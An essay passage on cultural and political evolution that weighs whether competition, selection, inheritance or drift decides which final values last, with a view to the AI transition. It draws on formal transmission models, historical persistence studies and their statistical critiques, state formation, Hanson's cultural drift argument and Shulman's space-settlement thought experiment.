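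Errors can also make bad values persist. Suppose one in every thousand successors of non-fanatics turns fanatical, nobody turns back, and fanaticism lowers growth by 5% in each round. The fanatics' share settles at the level where errors add fanatics as fast as selection removes them. That level equals the error rate divided by the disadvantage, a standard result that Frank derives for harmful mutations. Here it is 0.001 divided by 0.05, or 2%. If fanatics are dangerous even with a small share of influence, as Althaus and his co-authors fear, competition would not be enough to remove the danger.

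In this model, a single campaign that halved the number of fanatics would have no permanent effect, because their share returns to 2% from any starting point. But a school system or a method of training AI that halved the rate at which new fanatics appeared would hold their share at 1% for as long as it kept working. This gives the reformer at the foundation a reason to prefer institutions that will continue after the grant ends.

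### When success depends on numbers

A value's advantage may also depend on how many others hold it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. They often study it with replicator dynamics, a model that *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* places in the same mathematical family as the Price equation.

Suppose each pair of traders from the earlier game meets three times, with the same gains from each meeting as before, and honest traders stop trusting anyone who has cheated them. Over the three meetings, two honest traders gain 9 each, and two cheats gain 3 each. When an honest trader is paired with a cheat, the cheat gains 7 and the honest trader gains 2.

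If 40% of traders are honest and pairs form at random, an honest trader gains 4.8 on average and a cheat 4.6, so honesty spreads until everyone is honest. If 30% are honest, an honest trader gains 4.1 and a cheat 4.2, so honesty dies out. The tipping point is one third honest. Both end states are stable, and competition is equally intense on the way to either.

The sceptic's fourth premise fails here. A programme that raised the honest share from 32% to 35% would permanently change the outcome, even without lock-in or a pause in the competition, but one that raised it from 5% to 8% would achieve nothing. Nobody knows where the tipping points for political values lie, or whether the world is near one.

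History matters less if people can choose their partners. Even when honest traders are very rare, they gain more than the cheats if more than one in seven of their dealings are with each other, so their numbers can grow. Copies of one AI system might reach that share easily, since they would often work together and could perhaps recognise one another. That would help a small honest group to grow among cheats, but it would equally help a small group of fanatics who were loyal to each other.

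Some types do best when they are rare. Pirates prosper when there are many merchant ships and few other pirates, and do badly when pirates are common and the merchants have armed themselves. Their share tends to return to the same level wherever it started, so sinking half of them once has no lasting effect. The lasting value of starting with fewer fanatics depends partly on whether they need many others like themselves to succeed, as the cheats do, or do best as a small minority among people who trust them, which would make them more like the pirates.

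## How human societies pass on values, and what survived earlier upheavals

Being rare can also help a value survive, because parents who hold it may work harder to pass it on. A Zoroastrian couple in a town with no other Zoroastrians know their daughter won't pick up the faith from the neighbours, so they have to teach it themselves, whereas a Catholic couple in a Catholic town can leave much of the teaching to the school, the parish and other people's children. If minorities regularly make this extra effort, their values could last for centuries without any competitive advantage.

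### Parents, peers and institutions

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, modelled how people acquire culture. Children learn from their parents, from other adults such as teachers and priests, and from other children. Parents teach mainly their own children, so a value that only parents pass on spreads slowly. Friends can spread a value through a school in weeks, even if it makes people less likely to have children.

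Boyd and Richerson also studied conformity, the tendency to copy the majority at a rate higher than its share of the population. Suppose 60% of a village believes that people must always repay their debts. Each young person asks three adults at random and adopts the view most of them hold. About 65% of the next generation will then believe in repaying debts, and the majority will keep growing in later generations, although nobody has gained or lost money by holding either view.

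Institutions can pass values to more people than any family can. Writing on religion, Bisin, Carvalho and Verdier (2021) emphasise leaders and central authorities who deliberately steer what people believe. A ministry of education can teach every child in the country one version of history, even if their parents disagree with it. But the next government can rewrite the textbooks within a year, while it has little control over what families say at home.

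### Why minorities can last

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built parental effort into a model. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, imagine a population with two values, a and b. Each parent has one child, who starts with neither value. With probability d the child adopts the parent's value at home. Otherwise the child copies somebody picked at random from the whole population. If a share q of the population holds value a, the chance that a parent with value a raises a child with the same value is

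P = d_a + (1 − d_a) × q

Here d_a is the chance that teaching at home succeeds. The rest of the formula is the chance that it fails but the child happens to copy someone else with value a. A small minority is unlikely to pass on its value this second way, because q is close to zero.

Bisin and Verdier then derive how fast the share of value a changes:

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b)

The left side is the rate at which a's share grows. On the right, d_a and d_b are the chances that each group's teaching at home succeeds, so a's share grows whenever its holders teach more successfully than the others. The factor q(1 − q) is again the variance, and it makes change slow when nearly everyone agrees. The equation has no terms for wealth, territory or number of children.

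Parents in the model choose how hard to try. They love their children but judge their children's lives by their own values, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. A devout mother is sorry to see her son become an atheist even if he is a happy one. Let V_a measure how much she minds. If the cost of teaching is half the square of d, her best choice is

d_a = (1 − q) × V_a

A parent tries harder to pass on her values the more she minds her child holding different ones, and the fewer people share hers. Suppose 10% of people hold value a, and both groups mind equally, with V, the measure of how much they mind, at 0.6. Minority parents then succeed at home 54% of the time and majority parents only 6%, because majority parents can rely on everyone else to pass on their value. After one generation the minority has grown from 10% to about 14%, and it keeps growing until the groups are equal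 in size.

When the groups mind to different degrees, the share of value a settles at V_a / (V_a + V_b), where V_a and V_b measure how much each group minds. The formula comes from a presentation on the model by the economist Doruk Cetemen. A group that minds four times as much as its rivals ends up with 80% of the population. This result counts against the hope that tolerance will spread by itself, and it may help to explain why fanatical creeds survive.

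This is also a problem for the reformer at the foundation. As with copying errors, a single campaign would have no permanent effect. To make a lasting difference, he would have to change how much parents in an intolerant group mind their children taking up different values.

Selection is weaker here than in the log-odds formula, under which any lasting disadvantage eventually removes a value. Suppose both groups mind equally if their children adopt the other value, but holders of value a have 2% fewer children. If both groups taught equally well at home, value a would slowly disappear. But its holders try harder to teach it as they become rarer, so its share settles at about 49.5%. Even if they had half as many children as the others, they would still make up a third of the population.

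These results assume that families can make up for what society doesn't teach. Bisin and Verdier also consider a case where teaching at home works only if someone outside the family reinforces it. Children from a small minority seldom meet such a person, so the minority's values die out. In another paper of the same year, they showed that the population would converge on a single kind of preference if parents judged their children's lives by the children's own values. *Economics of cultural change* (2025) extends this kind of model by letting parents decide how open their children should be to other groups. Depending on what the parents choose, the groups merge, live together with their differences, or stop having contact.

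### Six hundred years in German towns

A model can show that values could last without a competitive advantage, but finding out whether they did takes historical evidence. The best-known attempt concerns antisemitism in Germany. When the Black Death arrived there in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and some towns murdered their Jewish inhabitants while others didn't. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) asked whether the towns that had carried out killings were more antisemitic nearly six centuries later. Their main results come from 325 places that had Jewish communities in both periods and clear records of what happened during the plague.

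Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in towns that had carried out a plague-era pogrom. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high there. People in those towns also wrote more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* and attacked synagogues more often in 1938, and a higher proportion of Jewish residents were deported.

The gap between towns in the 1928 election was only about one voter in a hundred, as the Nazis won just 2.6% of the national vote. The medieval record helps to predict which towns would turn violent, but it is of very little use for predicting what any one inhabitant would do. Voigtländer and Voth can't separate hatred of Jews from hatred of minorities in general, since Jews were the largest minority in both periods.

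Still, hatred of Jews seems to have lasted in places where hardly any Jews had lived for centuries, and where it brought no obvious economic benefit. Festivals and church art may have helped preserve it. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jewish community every year until 1968. Most of the towns were also small and received few newcomers.

The link was weaker in southern trading cities, in cities that grew quickly after 1750, and in northern cities that had belonged to the Hanseatic League, a medieval network of trading towns. This suggests that contact with outsiders weakens inherited hatred. But tolerant people may have been more willing to trade with strangers in the first place, in which case trade would explain less of the difference.

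### Women and the plough

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tests an argument made by the economist Ester Boserup. She argued that farming with a plough takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe, so in plough-farming societies men did most of the work in the fields and women worked at home. Over time, in her account, people came to believe that women belonged at home.

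Descendants of plough-using societies have less equal attitudes about gender today, and fewer women among them hold jobs, run businesses or enter politics. To test whether the plough was the cause, Alesina and colleagues compared regions by how useful a plough would have been there. The plough helps with some crops much more than others, and climate and soil determine which crops grow in a place, so this measure doesn't depend on what people believed about women.

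Alesina and colleagues also studied the daughters of immigrants to the United States. These women grew up under the same laws and in the same economy, but those whose ancestors had used the plough were still less likely to work outside the home. If the finding is right, a belief about women lasted after their families had stopped doing the work that first gave people a reason to hold it. Alesina and colleagues add that this doesn't mean only history matters.

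### Kelly's objection

The economist Morgan Kelly suspects that many findings of this kind are coincidences. Neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything, from rainfall and religion to income, so two unrelated things that both vary smoothly across a map will often correlate by chance. A researcher who treats 300 neighbouring towns as 300 independent pieces of evidence will therefore be far too confident in the result.

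Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, re-examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical cause in each with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map, and the random numbers often fit the data better. His later paper, *Understanding Persistence*, added simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half.

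Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated 250 towns and gave each a made-up "historical" number and a made-up "modern" number. The two numbers were unrelated, but each was similar to the corresponding number in nearby towns. A standard test should find a significant link between unrelated numbers about 5% of the time, but it found one in 38% of the simulations.

They then re-tested 30 published studies, removing broad geographical patterns and treating the data as a handful of large regions instead of hundreds of separate places. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5% level. The probability of seeing a link this strong by chance rose from below 0.1% to 18% for the plough, and from about 1% to 7% for medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote.

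A weaker result in Conley and Kelly's tests doesn't refute the original study. They tested one leading regression from each paper and stress that they aren't trying to disprove any individual study. For the pogrom paper, they chose a regression on votes, so they didn't test the sixfold difference in attacks. They write that history may matter enormously or hardly at all, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

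Joachim Voth, who co-wrote the pogrom study, defends the field in *Persistence*. He accepts that researchers sometimes credit the wrong cause or try many analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. But he questions whether the recent critiques are valid and concludes that persistence is real.

The comparison of immigrants' children answers only part of the objection. Women who live in the same country share most of their surroundings, but their ancestors' countries still form clusters on the map. The pogrom study has the advantage of comparing towns within Germany, and its result barely changes with a simple control for location. It seems fair to give the German finding moderate weight and the plough finding rather less.

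### When people stop following tradition

The pogrom study suggests that openness to outsiders weakens cultural inheritance. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn looked for a deeper cause. They started from a prediction from evolutionary anthropology that following your parents' customs makes more sense when your world resembles theirs.

Suppose a farmer can either sow on the date her parents used or run trials to find the best date, which would use up a tenth of her harvest. Sowing on the wrong date would lose her half the harvest. If there is a 10% chance that the climate has changed since her parents' day and made their date wrong, copying them loses her 5% of the harvest on average, so she should copy. If the chance is 40%, copying loses her 20% on average, so she should run the trials. The two options are equally good when the chance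 is 20%.

Giuliano and Nunn measured how much average temperatures varied from one 20-year generation to the next, between the years 500 and 1900, in the places where the ancestors of today's populations lived. People whose ancestors lived in more changeable climates say tradition matters less to them. Their societies have also changed more in practices such as polygamy, cousin marriage and women's work.

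The pattern also appears among descendants of immigrants to the United States. Those whose ancestors lived in changeable climates are more likely to marry outside their group and less likely to speak their ancestral language at home. Indigenous groups in the United States and Canada whose ancestors lived in such climates are also less likely to still speak their own languages.

Conley and Kelly re-tested the comparison between countries, which has only 72 observations. The probability of a chance result rose from about 1% to 28% when they added simple controls for world region and distance from the equator, and it was 7% with their preferred method. The comparison is therefore fragile, though the evidence from ethnic groups and migrants gives some independent support.

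If Giuliano and Nunn are right, the AI transition could greatly weaken tradition. Parents' advice about which trade to learn or how to save for old age might be useless by the time their children grow up, and children who stop trusting that advice may also stop listening to their parents about other things. That would make it harder to rely on ordinary upbringing to pass on good values.

But the evidence from migrants also suggests that attitudes to tradition change slowly. Families from stable climates kept their customs in a country with quite different conditions. A population that learned over many centuries to trust its elders may go on trusting them through a ten-year transition, even when their advice has become bad.

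The effect of rapid change also depends on the kind of value. Rapid change gives people direct reasons to revise their instrumental values, as when a failed crop shows a farmer that her sowing date is wrong. But no harvest can show her that she is wrong to love her country or to want heretics to suffer. Rapid change affects final values like these mainly if people abandon their whole tradition at once, and the creed they adopt in its place may be worse.

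### From farms to factories

The moves from foraging to farming and from farming to industry were closer in scale to what people expect from AI. The archaeologist Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that each remade human values. Foragers mostly disliked hierarchy, because small bands on the move had little use for it. Farmers accepted kings, rich landlords and the rule of husbands over wives. People in industrial societies again reject political and sexual hierarchy, tolerate some inequality of wealth, and are much less willing to accept violence.

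Morris recalls meeting an old man in a Greek village in 1982 who was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. A fellow student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris thinks this view was ordinary in a farming society and seemed strange to him and the other students because they came from an industrial one.

His explanation is largely the same as the sceptic's. Societies whose values suited their source of energy grew richer and stronger, and the others copied them or lost out. If he is right, the values that spread in an economy run by AI would be the ones that suited that economy, and campaigns in the 2020s would have little influence on which ones those were.

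The book includes replies from several critics. The classicist Richard Seaford thought Morris was reading modern ideas about competition and efficiency back into the past. The historian Jonathan Spence worried that such broad categories obscure how people lived. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people happen to hold from those they would be right to hold. She also doubted that people could sincerely hold values they regarded only as tools for running an economy.

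Classical Athens is also a difficult case for Morris. It was a farming society whose male citizens voted as equals, though they owned slaves and kept women out of politics. Industry doesn't reliably lead to liberal values either, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both had coal-powered industry. Conquerors also imposed their values on other societies, so some of the similarity between societies has military as well as economic causes.

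Morris's scheme covers only a small part of what people value, and this is its most important limit for this dispute. Medieval France, Ming China and the Ottoman Empire all lived mainly by farming and accepted hierarchy, but they disagreed about God, the afterlife, and what a good life was for. Farming may have selected for obedience to some ruler, but it didn't determine people's religious beliefs.

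Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker found a similar division in modern surveys from 65 societies, which they compared in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000). As countries industrialised, people tended to become less religious and less deferential to authority. As economies moved from factories to services, people valued tolerance, trust and self-expression more.

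Yet Inglehart and Baker found that historically Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox and Confucian societies still had different values after adjusting for wealth, and so did countries with a Communist past. The United States remained much more religious and traditional than expected for its income. Values in rich countries had changed in a common direction, but they had been different to begin with, and much of the difference remained.

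This heritage doesn't seem to depend much on people going to church. Inglehart and Baker found that members of different religions within one country were more like each other than like members of their own faith abroad. They concluded that schools and mass media now pass on a national culture that the churches once shaped. An institution can therefore still influence people who no longer belong to it, as long as other institutions take over the teaching.

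More recent evidence casts doubt on the idea that one global economy is making everyone's values alike. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that values had grown further apart overall, and most on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. For example, Australians came to care less about teaching children to obey, while Pakistanis came to care more.

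Neighbouring countries became more alike over the same period, and countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout, so wealth clearly matters. Forty years is also a short time for judging a claim about the next thousand years. But anyone who expects competition to produce one set of values soon has to explain why values diverged overall during four decades of fast trade and growth.

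Western attitudes to homosexuality, working women and sex before marriage have changed radically since the 1960s, as Voigtländer and Voth note. That is too fast for tolerant people to have replaced intolerant ones by having more children or conquering more land. Many people must have changed their minds or taught their children something different from what they had learned. In terms of the Price equation, most of the change came through transmission.

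### What lasted and what didn't

The values that changed most were those tied to how people earned a living and who held authority. Belief in the authority of kings and husbands, and in children's duty to obey, weakened in many societies once people moved from family farms to wage work, schools and cities. These values did not weaken everywhere or at once, and if the plough study is right, some lasted for generations after they stopped serving an economic purpose.

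Religious heritage, national identity and hostility to particular outsiders lasted better. They seldom stopped a society from adopting new machines. Japan could industrialise without becoming Christian, and a Bavarian town could get electric light and keep its festival. This fits the idea that selection acts strongly on values that affect performance, while inheritance and drift determine the others.

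That gives some support to the reformer's claim that the starting mix matters, but the best-documented value known to have survived is the kind of hatred he wants to reduce. It lasted in quiet towns where people had little reason to question it. It faded in places with trade and newcomers, which suggests that bringing strangers together may do more good than telling people to be tolerant.

The sceptic can fairly reply that six centuries is short on the scale she has in mind, and that people raised the next generation through every one of these upheavals. A peasant's grandson who went to work in a cotton mill had still learned his prayers from his mother. If AI systems take over most of the work and much of the teaching, the next holders of power may never have had parents who cared what they believed.

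## What war and rivalry between states have selected for

A state gets its values from its rulers, laws and schools, and sometimes from a foreign army, rather than from parents. Rivalry between states has eliminated hundreds of them, so if competition decides which final values survive, the history of states is a good place to look for the effect.

Suppose a duke starts drafting peasants into his army. He may conquer the neighbouring county, which then ceases to exist as a state, and order its schools to teach his religion. A count further off may start his own draft to avoid being conquered too. Only the conquest is selection in the strict sense. Copying and imposed teaching are forms of cultural inheritance, though rivalry drives both. The distant count copies only the draft and keeps his own faith, but the conquered county gets the duke's religion as well.

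### Why Europe has so few states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that each state has to look after its own safety because no government stands above states to protect them. States that do this badly suffer for it, and others copy those that do it well, so states grow more alike whatever their rulers believe.

One of Waltz's examples is the Soviet delegation to the Genoa conference of 1922. The Bolsheviks had scorned ordinary diplomacy, but now they wanted trade deals, so Lenin told the head of the delegation to avoid big words. The example supports Waltz's claim about how states behave, but it is much weaker evidence about their final values, because the Soviet government learned its rivals' manners and then stayed communist for almost seventy years.

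The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that the modern state grew out of the offices rulers set up to pay for war. To pay the soldiers they needed, rulers counted their subjects, taxed them and borrowed from merchants. Rulers with many soldiers but few merchants fell behind rulers who had both, and so did rich cities with too few soldiers.

According to *Millennium of European State Formation*, a review essay on Tilly, Europe had over 1,000 independent political units around the years 900 to 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century. First Things' *State-formation*, which draws on an earlier book that Tilly edited, gives 500 units in 1500 and twenty-something four centuries later. The starting figure depends on what counts as independent, since a medieval bishop could govern his own lands and still owe obedience to an emperor. But on either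 count, at least nine in ten disappeared. War didn't cause every disappearance, since some states, such as Castile and Aragon, were joined by a marriage.

### How kings beat richer towns

Nobody in 1300 could have been sure that kingdoms would outcompete other kinds of political organisation. Hendrik Spruyt's *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994) describes three kinds that were then competing for the profits of long-distance trade: territorial states such as France, city-states such as Venice, and leagues of towns such as the Hansa. In the middle of the fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland possessions took in 60% more revenue than France. By some estimates, Genoa could raise an army of 40,000 in 1295, while the French standing army some 150 years later had about 14,000 men.

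Spruyt thinks kings won because they could control their own subjects and therefore keep promises to outsiders. The Hansa couldn't do either very well. Its towns never agreed on a single currency or set of weights, and when it signed a treaty, each town decided whether to ratify it. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of member towns so they would know which ships could claim Hanseatic privileges. The league refused because it feared England would tempt the towns away one by one. Because the towns had little control over each other, their merchants relied on family ties to organise trade. To keep those ties strong, Hanseatic rules forbade marriage to outsiders, and a merchant could lose two fingers for going into business with an outsider.

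Recognition by other rulers mattered too. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the Hansa but accepted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as separate cities. The league had more resources than any one of these towns, so weakness can't explain the refusal. Spruyt argues that a league without borders, whose members might or might not obey it, didn't fit into a system of territories with one ruler each. Recognition also helps to explain why tiny principalities survived in Germany until well into the nineteenth century, even though many larger neighbours could have annexed them.

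Imitation explains much of the rest of the sovereign state's spread. German princes copied the laws and offices of territorial states, and towns left the Hanseatic League for a prince's protection. Spruyt acknowledges other causes, including new trade routes, better ships and migrating herring, and he doesn't claim that the sovereign state was the best possible arrangement.

His account fits poorly with the view of the sceptic at the foundation, who expects competition to pick final values. Catholic France, under absolute monarchs, and Protestant England, under a king in parliament, both survived the competition between states because each had a central authority that could tax and make binding agreements. Competition favoured an institution that people with very different purposes could use.

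### A simulation of three thousand years of war

Europe is only one case, and historians can tell a plausible story about almost any single case. Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to history, and his colleagues took a more systematic approach in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), which simulated societies across Africa, Asia and Europe. They divided the map into squares 100 kilometres on a side and put a community in each square that people could farm. A community could have traits that help large numbers of strangers live under one government, such as trust in people outside the tribe or a professional bureaucracy. Left alone, communities tended to lose these traits because maintaining them took resources, but states with more of them held together longer and won more wars.

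When one state beat another in the simulation, it took a square of land and sometimes replaced the local culture with its own. Mountains helped defenders, and better military technology made cultural replacement more likely. Turchin and his colleagues started horse-based technology, such as chariots and cavalry, next to the Eurasian steppe and let it spread from there.

A model that simulated the rise of large states accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when real ones appeared, based on maps covering 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Without the spread of military technology, the model accounted for only 16%.

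That is a good fit for such a simple model, but it leaves the cause in doubt. Anything else that spread outwards from the edge of the steppe over the same centuries could have produced a similar map. Morgan Kelly raised a similar objection to studies of persistence. Nobody measured the cooperative traits themselves, so their presence is an assumption, and the match between the maps is only indirect evidence for it.

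Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, built a model of the same regions and period in which states expand, conquer each other and sometimes collapse. The model matched the historical record accurately only when Bennett added several regional advances in warfare and farming that it didn't predict. If those advances had come elsewhere or at another time, other states would have grown large, so war may reliably produce large states without determining which states those will be.

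The trend towards bigger and more complex societies isn't steady either. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, increases in complexity seem to be more common than decreases, but many societies shrank or repeatedly grew and collapsed because they failed to find institutions that could hold a larger territory. The newer statistical studies also share much of their data. Of the eight quantitative works on the growth of social complexity in the review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, six draw on one database of past societies, so an error there could affect most of them.

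### Conquest since 1945

*State Death* (2007), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, reports that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, although Waltz thought that states seldom die. Since 1945, however, violent takeovers of whole states have almost stopped. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced, and she warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences change.

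Newer research makes the change look smaller. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to seize whole states became rare, but governments kept trying to seize parts of other states far more often than earlier studies had recognised. Douglas Lemke extended the count to groups that hold territory without recognition, such as the government of Somaliland. According to a review by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, he found that the norm against conquest seems to have lowered the death rate of these groups more than that of recognised states. This is odd if the norm works as Fazal describes, because a rule about respecting recognised borders should help recognised states most. Nuclear weapons and American alliances may explain some of the peace.

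Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strained the norm against territorial conquest more than anything else since the Second World War, as Fazal wrote that year in *The Return of Conquest?*. She feared that a Russian success would encourage other governments to redraw borders by force.

Even with its exceptions, the norm against conquest has weakened the sceptic's main mechanism, selection through war, for eighty years. A badly governed state in 1700 risked being partitioned by its neighbours. Today the people of such a state may stay poor for generations while its borders and its rulers' creed remain unchanged. The survival of values since 1945 therefore doesn't prove that they are competitive. The sceptic can answer that this eighty-year pause is short and may already be ending.

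Toppling a government also doesn't guarantee that the victor's values will last. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States wanted to replace the regimes rather than annex the land. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan after twenty years.

### One country, two victors

Germany is a better case for separating what war decides from what victors bring with them. American troops captured Leipzig in April 1945 but handed it to the Soviet army that July, because the Allies had already agreed on the boundaries of their occupation zones. People in Leipzig then spent more than four decades under communist rule, while people in Frankfurt lived in a capitalist democracy, and neither group had chosen its system.

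The war against Nazi Germany selected for industrial strength and useful allies. The Soviet Union and the United States, which won it together, both had factories, oil and enormous numbers of soldiers, and each needed the other's help. But they had inherited opposed ideologies from the revolutions of 1917 and 1776, and disagreed about property, religion and elections. After the war, each half of Germany got its occupiers' ideology.

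The division of Germany was close to an experiment, since the two halves had been one country. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, used surveys taken after reunification in 1990 to study how communism had affected people's views. East Germans favoured redistribution and state support more than West Germans did, even after adjusting for what each person stood to gain. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

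About a third of the gap arose because East Germans, left poorer by communism, gained more from redistribution, according to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*. But they were also much more likely to think that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how a person's life turns out.

East German opinion was moving towards West German opinion, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would close in one to two generations. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023), which added survey answers from 2017, suggests it will take longer. The gap remained 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. Even young East Germans favoured more state involvement, which Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute to attitudes passed on by parents.

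An imposed value lasts much longer if its decline slows over time. If a gap of 10 points shrinks by 2.5 points every decade, it disappears in forty years. If it halves every twenty years, it is still 2.5 points after forty years and about 0.3 points after a century. The gap is 5 points after twenty years in both cases, so an early estimate can easily understate how long it will last.

This gives the reformer some support, because institutions that lasted 45 years changed what people wanted from their government, and some of the change outlived the institutions. The sceptic can reply that the West's economy outperformed the East's, that the East joined the West in 1990, and that eastern opinion has since moved closer to western opinion. She would be right that rivalry between the systems mattered in the end. But the preferences in these surveys are mostly about means rather than ends. Somebody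 who thinks poverty comes from bad luck will want a larger welfare state than somebody who blames laziness, even if both care equally about the poor. So the study is weak evidence about final values, though it is good evidence about political beliefs.

### Hanson's worry about drift

Robin Hanson, who once described a future of fierce competition among copied workers, now worries that cultures face too little competition. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave in 2024. He thinks selection between species matters more for adaptation than selection within them, and he claims the same for cultures. For most of history the world had huge numbers of small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war removed those with harmful customs. States then merged them into a few hundred national cultures, and he thinks a single elite culture now dominates most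 of those. War and hunger now kill far fewer people, so cultures hardly ever die. Customs also change faster than ever, and little removes the harmful changes.

Hanson argues in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that people constantly test their means against results but seldom test their most abstract goals in the same way. A driver, for example, compares routes to town to find the best one, but gets her idea of a good route from her culture. Hanson thinks modern people refuse rituals that nobody can justify and rely more than earlier people did on general goals they inherited without checking. He predicts "hell to pay" and, in a passage that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reproduces, says he has come to see his own culture as broken.

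Hanson uses the word "drift" more broadly than the definition given earlier. He includes activists' successful efforts to change a culture, because no competition tested the change. Under the earlier definition, those efforts are deliberate transmission.

His claim about a single world culture seems to conflict with the surveys of 76 countries, which found that values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022. He could answer that elites have become more alike even if whole populations haven't. Another objection is that a custom can hinder a culture's growth and still benefit the people who follow it. Small families may lower a country's future population, but many parents prefer them. Some changes that look aimless may also be people dropping rules that no longer serve a purpose.

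Hanson thinks differences in birth rates are the main selection pressure left, and that they take centuries to work. The log-odds formula also gives a timescale of centuries. Suppose a religious group makes up 1% of a country and has four children per couple while everyone else has two. If every child stays in the group, the group's odds double each generation, and it reaches half the population in about 200 years, counting thirty years to a generation. If a quarter of the children leave and join the majority, the group's share approaches one half but never exceeds it. Nobody expects the AI transition to be that far off. If Hanson is right about the present, people's values at the start of the transition will come more from teaching, fashion and politics than from recent competition. That makes the reformer's work more relevant at the start, whatever happens afterwards.

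### Values that travelled with the winners

Wars have changed what people value. Most of Latin America is Christian because Spain and Portugal conquered it. But Spanish soldiers won with steel, horses, local allies and the help of smallpox, none of which had much to do with Catholic doctrine. Conquerors with the same advantages and a different religion would have spread that religion instead. In the Price equation this still counts as selection, because Catholics gained territory. It does little to support the sceptic, though, because Catholicism, like the devout shipping family's values, spread through an advantage that didn't come from the values themselves. If the winners of the transition to advanced AI also succeed for reasons unrelated to their values, the values they inherited could spread very far.

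Some values affect the result more directly. Spruyt mentions the Huguenots, Protestants who fled France, and the Jews who moved from Antwerp to Amsterdam. Both migrations had large economic consequences. Rivalry gave rulers some reason to be tolerant, but only towards people who could leave and would be useful elsewhere.

Norms about fighting are another likely case. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* compares the norms of herding peoples on matters such as family life, punishment and raiding. The more two groups differed in their norms about raiding, the less their members cooperated with each other, and this link was stronger than for any other kind of norm. The researchers read this as a sign that competition between groups has acted most strongly on norms of war. It could also mean that groups that already cooperate come to agree about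 whom they may raid.

On balance, war and rivalry between states have selected strongly for tax offices, disciplined armies and governments that can keep a promise. They have selected less consistently for the values that support these institutions, such as loyalty to people one has never met. They have selected very little for what people ultimately live for, partly because rulers could usually copy a rival's army without copying his religion.

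Copying the winning form of state wasn't always so easy. To match the kings, the Hansa would have needed a central authority that could command its towns, but the towns valued their independence. Those that valued self-government for its own sake could not accept such an authority without giving up some of the self-government they wanted it to protect. Hamburg and Bremen came closest to keeping theirs, and are still self-governing states within Germany.

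## Whether any patient actor can copy the winning strategy

Unlike the Hansa towns, a shipowner who loves paintings can copy a successful rival without giving up what he values. If the rival has a faster ship, the shipowner can build one like it, earn the same profits and buy his paintings later. The sceptic at the foundation needs cases like the Hansa to be common, because her second premise is that some final values do better in competition than others.

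### Postponing the good life

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term future, challenged that premise in the setting where it looks most convincing. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The premise looks convincing here because the Eudaimonians will keep stopping to build homes, so the Locusts seem certain to take nearly everything.

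Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians can expand at almost full speed, without stopping to build, until they get to the most distant galaxies they can reach. On the way, they only have to carry an instruction to start building when they arrive.

He estimated how much that instruction would slow them down. The fastest way to settle space is probably to send probes that build copies of themselves wherever they land. Each probe needs an AI system, star charts and a library of technology, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to create happy lives at the end, or just to obey later orders from home, might increase that data by one part in a billion. The engines, fuel and factories weigh far more than the data storage, so the probe might travel slower by only one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would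 be a hundredth of a light year behind, a delay of less than four days at close to the speed of light.

Luck would matter much more than this. Stars are unevenly spaced, and meteorites and exploding stars would destroy some probes on both sides.

Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies recede faster than any probe could follow. Only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable, and over that distance the same handicap of one part in a trillion is too small to matter. It would matter if the race could go on forever. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts could surround them.

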